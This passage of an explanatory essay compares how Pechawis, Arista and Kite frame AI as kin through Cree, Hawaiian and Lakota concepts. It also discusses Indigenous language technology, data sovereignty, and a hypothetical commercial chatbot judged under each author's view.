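Models also seem to find it easier to understand a language than to produce it. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), a Meta project, had models translate Bible passages from English into 1,560 languages. Many general-purpose models could interpret languages in which they could not write anything even remotely like the real language. Meta's specialised system did much better, achieving results above a trivial level from about 1,600 languages and into about 1,200. An AI guest might therefore be able to follow a Cree conversation well before it could take part in one.

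Linguists have had more success with Cree by writing its rules into software. GiellaLT's *Plains Cree documentation* describes a program that analyses Cree words for a dictionary, a spellchecker and a language course. The program contains about 16,500 word stems, two thirds of them verbs. Arppe (2025), in *Analyzing and generating English phrases with finite-state methods*, added tools that match simple English phrases to the correct inflected Cree word. These programs can't hold a conversation, but linguists can check the rules they use.

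Pechawis was predicting what an advanced, self-aware AI could do, so none of this refutes him. But "trivial" seems to leave out that even a very capable AI would need someone to learn from, and most knowledge of Cree is with speakers and in archives, recordings and teaching materials. This could strengthen his proposal, because an AI that needed Cree teachers would have to come as a guest. If its developers simply took the material, however, it could learn without being a guest.

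### Who controls the language data?

Control over the language is therefore part of the second proposal, although Pechawis doesn't discuss it. An AI at a ceremony might also be a company's recording device. Pechawis's own practice with the elders' recordings in his drum suggests that developers should ask permission before collecting Cree recordings, and ask again when circumstances change, as he did after Nahanee's death.

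Feakins reports that ownership and control of digitised Indigenous language data are unsettled in Canada. McLauchlan wrote in July 2026 that the federal government had given no concrete details about how it would ensure Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about themselves. The Assembly of First Nations was drafting its own recommendations on AI.

Meanwhile, false material about Indigenous languages and cultures is spreading. The First Peoples' Cultural Council, which supports language revitalisation in British Columbia, warns that false information can do disproportionate harm to languages with few living fluent speakers. FPCC (2026) cites AI-generated vocabulary books and a news report that Amazon removed a questionable Plains Cree book after journalists contacted the company. CBC's *Be wary of AI-generated content on Indigenous cultures, say experts*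 (2026) also warns about invented elders' teachings. An AI trained on such material could learn a form of Cree that nobody speaks.

Baker (2026), in *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say*, reports that Inuit developers want language technology to remain community-owned, partly to defend against malicious uses of AI. Simon Fraser University's First Languages AI Reality project is training models on at-risk languages and building lessons from them to produce more human speakers, according to SFU News' *FLAIR project at SFU harnesses AI to revive Indigenous languages* (2026). Pechawis imagined people teaching an AI Cree so that it could join them, whereas in this project the AI mostly teaches people.

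### After the essay

A larger group, the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group, soon took up the essay's central question. Lewis helped lead the group, which held workshops in March and May 2019. Participants, including Cree people, considered what relationship people should have with AI from an Indigenous perspective. Davidson (2020) describes the resulting position paper, which deliberately mixes design guidelines, essays, artworks, poems and descriptions of prototypes.

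Like the essay, the paper refuses to put humans alone at the centre and considers protocols for dealing with non-humans. Lewis added that people should teach AI systems "to treat us with respect", which gives the machines an obligation that Pechawis's section leaves vague. The group also paid more attention to data. Caroline Running Wolf, a Crow contributor, said that for Indigenous communities data includes "the sacred stories and voices of our ancestors".

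The working group led to a research programme called Abundant Intelligences. Explaining the name in the 2022 interview, Lewis said that AI research has narrowed to machine learning and to a poor notion of intelligence that leaves out whether someone contributes to the well-being of their community and territory. His criticism extends Pechawis's concern with developers' values to an earlier stage, when researchers decide what counts as intelligent. Lewis does not claim that Indigenous people "have some lock on the right way to do this".

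Pechawis seems to have published little about AI since 2018. He discussed performance art, AI and protocols in an episode of *InDigital Insights*, a webcast series of interviews and talks with Indigenous artists, but the series provides only a one-line description of the conversation. It is therefore unclear whether he still expects the machines to come as guests.

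## How does the Cree section differ from the Hawaiian and Lakota ones?

In the essay by Lewis and colleagues, Arista starts from the way Hawaiians treat the land that feeds them, and Kite starts from stones. Unlike Pechawis's, their arguments don't require a self-aware machine, so both can discuss the AI that companies already sell. But they say less than Pechawis about what an AI would be like as a member of a family.

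### Arista: AI as land

Arista proposes that people think of AI as ʻĀIna, a play on ʻāina, the Hawaiian word for land, with the letters A and I capitalised. Arista says people should treat AI "as we would all that nourishes and supports us".

She uses the story of Hāloa to explain how people can be related to what nourishes them. Wākea, the sky, and his daughter Hoʻohōkūikalani, who generates the stars, had a stillborn son called Hāloa. The kalo plant (taro) grew from his body in the earth and became the main food of the Hawaiian people. A second son was also named Hāloa. Hawaiians still pound kalo into a paste called poi, and out of respect they avoid arguing at meals when it is present.

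In this story the elder brother feeds the family, and the family treats him with respect. Arista's comparison of AI to land puts it among the relatives who provide, though she doesn't say that AI is an elder brother. Her comparison begins to answer the question of what an AI would owe people, which Pechawis leaves open.

The land fed people without a company having to build it first, whereas an AI may nourish only its owners, which weakens the comparison. Arista's wording is tentative ("might we consider"), and her proposal works better as a standard for the AI people should build than as a description of AI today.

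Arista's standard is pono, which means correct, balanced and beneficial to everyone in a relationship. She writes that people can judge how good life is only by how both the land and its people are faring, and that Hawaiian thought makes it hard to reduce pono to "a measure of one". As a precedent, she cites King Kamehameha III, who celebrated the return of Hawaiian rule after a British occupation in 1843 by declaring that righteousness, or pono, perpetuates the life of the land. He was applying an old concept to a new situation, and Arista wants to do the same with AI. She also points out that Ito's "flourishing" is nothing new to Hawaiians, who have long judged conduct by it. She is friendlier to Ito than the joint introduction is, although her version of flourishing includes the land.

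Arista's complaint about present-day AI concerns mana, which is power, life force or prestige. People imagine AI as a tool or slave that increases the mana and wealth of its developers. She thinks this upsets the balance between people and AI, and among people, and threatens the earth's capacity to sustain them. Her complaint would still apply to a company that treated its AI politely but kept all the benefit for itself.

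She then turns to aloha. In 2015 she began posting one word a day to a Facebook group, "365 Days of Aloha", to show that the word means more than the "love, hello and goodbye" of the tourist industry. Definitions weren't enough, so she added songs, chants and recordings, imagining that she was "training a virtual audience". She also sought corrections to her own mistranslations. She calls this reciprocal teaching and learning aʻo aku aʻo mai, and says that people should be humble enough to learn from AI too. Pechawis hopes for "knowledge sharing" between humans and machines, but his practical suggestions are nearly all about what people would teach the AI.

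### Kite: stones, spirits and mines

Kite begins by asking how people could have relations with AI without an ontology, or account of what exists, "that defines who can be our relations". Most people regard the objects around them as neither intelligent nor alive. In her view, they have to recognise non-humans as beings before they can have a proper relationship with any of them.

Kite quotes Deloria, who wrote that any fool can treat a living thing as a machine by using enough force, and that the result is slavery. She goes further and says that nothing can escape enslavement under an ontology that "can enslave even a single object". This doesn't follow logically, since people can use a hammer without enslaving their dog. Her claim is more convincing as history. "Making Kin with the Machines" notes in its joint conclusion that scientists and preachers declared Indigenous people non-human.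 Once people accept a category of things they may use without limit, the powerful can put other people into it.

Kite's model for a good relationship is the huŋká, a Lakota ceremony for making relatives. It gives two people a relationship to each other and to everyone else who has been through it. The ethnographer James R. Walker, whom Kite quotes, wrote that a person who wants to become huŋká should first consider whether he can provide for the feasts, then give away all his possessions and ask his relatives and friends to give as well. Kite takes the principle of reciprocity from the ceremony, which is for human relatives, and does not suggest holding one for a computer.

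The huŋká is also relevant to the worry Pechawis's dinner guest had that AI is an exploitative technology. In the ceremony, making a relative is very expensive for the person who does it. A company that calls its chatbot a companion and charges a monthly fee reverses this, because the user pays for the relationship the company offers.

Kite also has a firmer view than Pechawis on where spirits come from. In Lakota cosmology, as she describes it, a powerful entity called Tákuškaŋškaŋ gives beings their breath (niyá) and their spirit (šiču), which comes from the stars. People can see, draw out and bribe spirits but cannot create them, and no being can give itself a spirit. This rules out two common science fiction plots, in which a computer comes to life on its own or its inventor brings it to life.

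Pechawis asks whether an AI would automatically attain a spirit when it became self-aware. If Kite is right, self-awareness could not produce a spirit, and any spirit in a machine would have come from outside, perhaps long before the machine was first switched on. Kite asks whether machines already contain such spirits but does not answer. Machines could have spirits despite being manufactured, because she lists regalia and weapons among the beings capable of agency.

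Kite's stones come from her grandfather, Standing Cloud, who says that the ancestors in his hand will speak through him about what they see happening in the world. For Kite, stones know things and want to help. AI is made of materials from the earth as well as code, and "relations with AI are therefore relations with exploited resources". To approach AI ethically, people would have to reconsider the status of every component, all the way back to the mines. In her 2023 dissertation, quoted in MIT List Visual Arts Center's *List Projects 31* (2025), she repeats the claim, calls computers "melted stones" and traces the mined materials to Unčí Makȟá, Grandmother Earth.

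Near the end of her section, Kite says that she is not arguing about which entities qualify as relations or are intelligent enough to deserve relationships. This is hard to reconcile with her opening question and with her suggestion, halfway through, that the test could be whether something has an interior life. She may mean that once people accept the Lakota view, entities don't have to pass a test. In that case her conclusion would apply equally to objects such as a toaster or a wedding ring. She seems to accept that, since she called a later paper "How to Build Anything Ethically". According to UBC Blogs' *AI and relationships*, that paper draws on Lakota teachings to compare the right way to build a sweat lodge with the right way to build an AI system.

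### The three sections point by point

| | Arista | Pechawis | Kite |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes AI a relation | People can treat it as they treat the land that feeds them | All things have a place in the circle of kinship | The stones in it are ancestors, and non-humans are beings already |
| Which AI | Current AI and whatever follows it | Conscious machines of the future, though the argument covers all machines | Any AI, including its materials |
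| Consciousness or spirit | Not discussed; the question is what mana AI should have | Assumes consciousness; leaves questions about spirit open | Intelligence is not a test; humans cannot create spirits |
| Conduct owed | Keep the relationship pono; teach and learn | Welcome AI into language and culture; love | Reciprocity, extending back to the mines |
| Main danger | Developers take the mana and upset the balance | Powerful AIs carry out destructive values | People treat beings as resources, which leads to slavery |

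Pechawis is the only one of the three who reports raising the idea with other people and meeting opposition. Arista and Kite mention no such test, so their friends might have objected too. He is also the only one to ask whether a particular person would accept an AI, a question Goulet answered with "yes, but with a proviso". Kite does not describe an AI seeking acceptance. Arista asks how people should treat AI but does not discuss whether anyone might refuse to have it as kin.

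AI also has a different place in the family in each section. Goulet first suggested a younger sibling (nisîmis), someone the family looks after. Kite describes stones as ancestors, and Arista describes land as a provider. People listen to ancestors and depend on land, so both comparisons give AI, or what it is made of, a higher standing than a younger sibling. This difference is easy to exaggerate, because Goulet also suggested "older sister", and Kite's respect is for the stones, not necessarily for what a company's software tells people.

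### Guests, instruments and practice partners

Kite's later work sharpens that last distinction. In *Dreamlike Star*, which the MIT List Visual Arts Center exhibited from January to May 2025, she turned three months of her dreams into geometric Lakota symbols and laid them out in stones on a mirrored floor, in an arrangement musicians can read as a score. When Kite performs the work, sensors on her body and on a long braid of hair record her movements, and the data alter the sound and the video. ArtReview's March 2025 profile, *Kite*, reports that she calls AI a vessel, an instrument or some other kind of conduit, and does not regard it as a collaborator.

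Kite does collaborate with stones. The MIT List Visual Arts Center describes another of her stone scores as a collaboration with the Lakota musician Santee Witt "and with the stones themselves". So in Kite's practice the material in the machine can be a partner, while the AI is a channel. Pechawis's wired drum was also a channel, to the spirit world. But by 2018 he had imagined the machine as a guest with a mind of its own, which Kite has not done.

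An older piece in the same exhibition, *Her hair was heavy* (2019), includes text that Kite generated with GPT-2, an early language model. The speaker repeatedly asks, "Am I real? I should be real, right?" The piece ends with a version of the Lord's Prayer addressed to uranium. Kite made it while researching the effects of nuclear weapons development on Indigenous people, and she writes that it "turns away from healthy relationships with stones". She gives the question to a rambling voice in a performance about people worshipping and misusing what they dig up, whereas a machine that sincerely asked whether it was real might interest Pechawis as a possible visitor.

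The two artists also differ about language. Pechawis expects machines to learn Cree, while in Kite's account humans have been doing the language learning. She told Garcia in 2019 that Western work on AI interested her because people had to write a new language "in order to communicate with rocks". She also said that anyone who builds AI in a completely good way need not worry about a murderous "cyborg monster", because the AI would not come out of a "hellish world-ending ontology". Pechawis fears obedient machines more than murderous ones. Kite's approach would address his fear too if "completely good" covers a system's purpose as well as how its metals are mined, but not if it only means cleaner mining.

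Arista's later work has more to do with protecting knowledge than with kinship. In *I ka wā ma mua, ka wā ma hope*, written after the 2019 workshops on Indigenous protocol and AI, she says she wants to "ward knowledge (kapu)" as her ancestors did. She fears that digital media spread wrong and inexact knowledge so fast that they could do lasting damage to the foundations of knowledge. She accepts that chants, prayers and histories can be called data, but not if "data" means something impersonal that exists apart from relationships. This doesn't contradict Pechawis, who leaves it to hosts whether to invite an AI into sacred ceremonies, but his first concern is what people might share rather than what should stay protected.

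She would like Hawaiians to use AI as they used print. When print reached Hawaiʻi in the early nineteenth century, she told Adams (2022) in *What we can learn from an Indigenous approach to AI*, Hawaiians used it to augment their oral traditions and kept chanting and dancing. Her example for AI is "some kind of chatty personality" with which learners could practise Hawaiian without the shame of making mistakes in front of a person. Once they had gained courage, they would speak with their community. This AI would be useful without being a guest or a sister, and if it worked, learners would need it less and less. Her Stanford Law School biography describes a related aim of using machine learning to apply traditional ways of organising Hawaiian knowledge to written and oral sources, so that the community has better access to them.

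Kite has moved into building institutions. She directs the Wíhaŋble S'a Center at Bard College in New York State, and by November 2025 Bard had announced that she would join Lewis as codirector of Abundant Intelligences. In March 2026 she told Chronogram that the most important Indigenous ethical value is reciprocity, which she described as giving more than one takes "from the land, the deer, the trees". She wants to develop new kinds of AI rather than criticise existing ones, and says the new kinds often do not look like ChatGPT or Claude. Her center plans to store the dream and brain data it collects on sovereign Indigenous land, under rules that elders define. This plan brings Kite close to Arista's concern with guarding knowledge, and both have gone further on this than Pechawis's section does.

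### One chatbot, three sets of demands

None of the three authors analyzes an ordinary commercial product, so the example here applies their ideas but is not theirs. Suppose a company sells subscriptions to a chatbot that speaks some Cree and Hawaiian. Nobody has good evidence that the chatbot is conscious. Its servers contain copper, gold and other metals from several mines.

Following Arista, the company would have to work out who gains and who loses among its subscribers, the people whose writing trained the chatbot, the places that supply its electricity and water, and the next generation in those places. Happy customers and high profits would not be enough if others lost out. Users would correct the chatbot when it got their language wrong, and would let it correct them. A family might borrow from the custom about poi and agree not to use the chatbot to win arguments at dinner.

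Pechawis's section would draw attention to the values the chatbot had learned from its developers and to how its biggest customers were using it. He would have more reason for alarm if the company sold the same system to a government that was taking Indigenous land. A Cree-speaking household could discuss what to call the chatbot, or whether to call it anything. Under Goulet's proviso, they could treat it very differently from a grandchild. Pechawis's proposal to invite AIs into cultural life concerns self-aware machines, so it does not clearly extend to this chatbot.

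On Kite's account, the company's duties begin before the chatbot exists. The company would need to know where each metal came from, who lives there, and what the people and the land received in return. Users would share some of this responsibility, since their demand helps fund more servers. These duties would be hard to meet in practice. Three MBA students at Kite's center are researching the environmental impacts of AI and data storage, which Chronogram reports are remarkably difficult to calculate. Kite also objects to critics expecting more of Indigenous people who use AI than of anyone else, so the company and its other customers would have to meet the same demands.

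Suppose the company reforms its supply chain, uses recycled metal where it can and compensates the mining communities generously. That would meet much of what Kite demands. Arista's complaint would remain if the developers still kept nearly all the mana, and Pechawis's would remain if the government kept its contract. If the company instead gave the chatbot to a Hawaiian community to run for its own benefit, on the same servers, that would remove much of Arista's objection but leave the mines as they were.

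The accounts also differ over which part of the system is the relative. If the company moves the chatbot to new servers and scraps the old ones, a family that calls the chatbot nisîmis, their younger sibling, still has that sibling, but for Kite the ancestors are in the scrapped servers. If the company instead deletes the chatbot and keeps the servers, the family has lost a sibling, but the stones are still there. Pechawis could accept duties toward the scrapped servers as well, because "all things" includes them, but he writes about relationships with AIs and never mentions what they are made of. Kite's section gives little guidance on whether deleting the software would wrong anyone.
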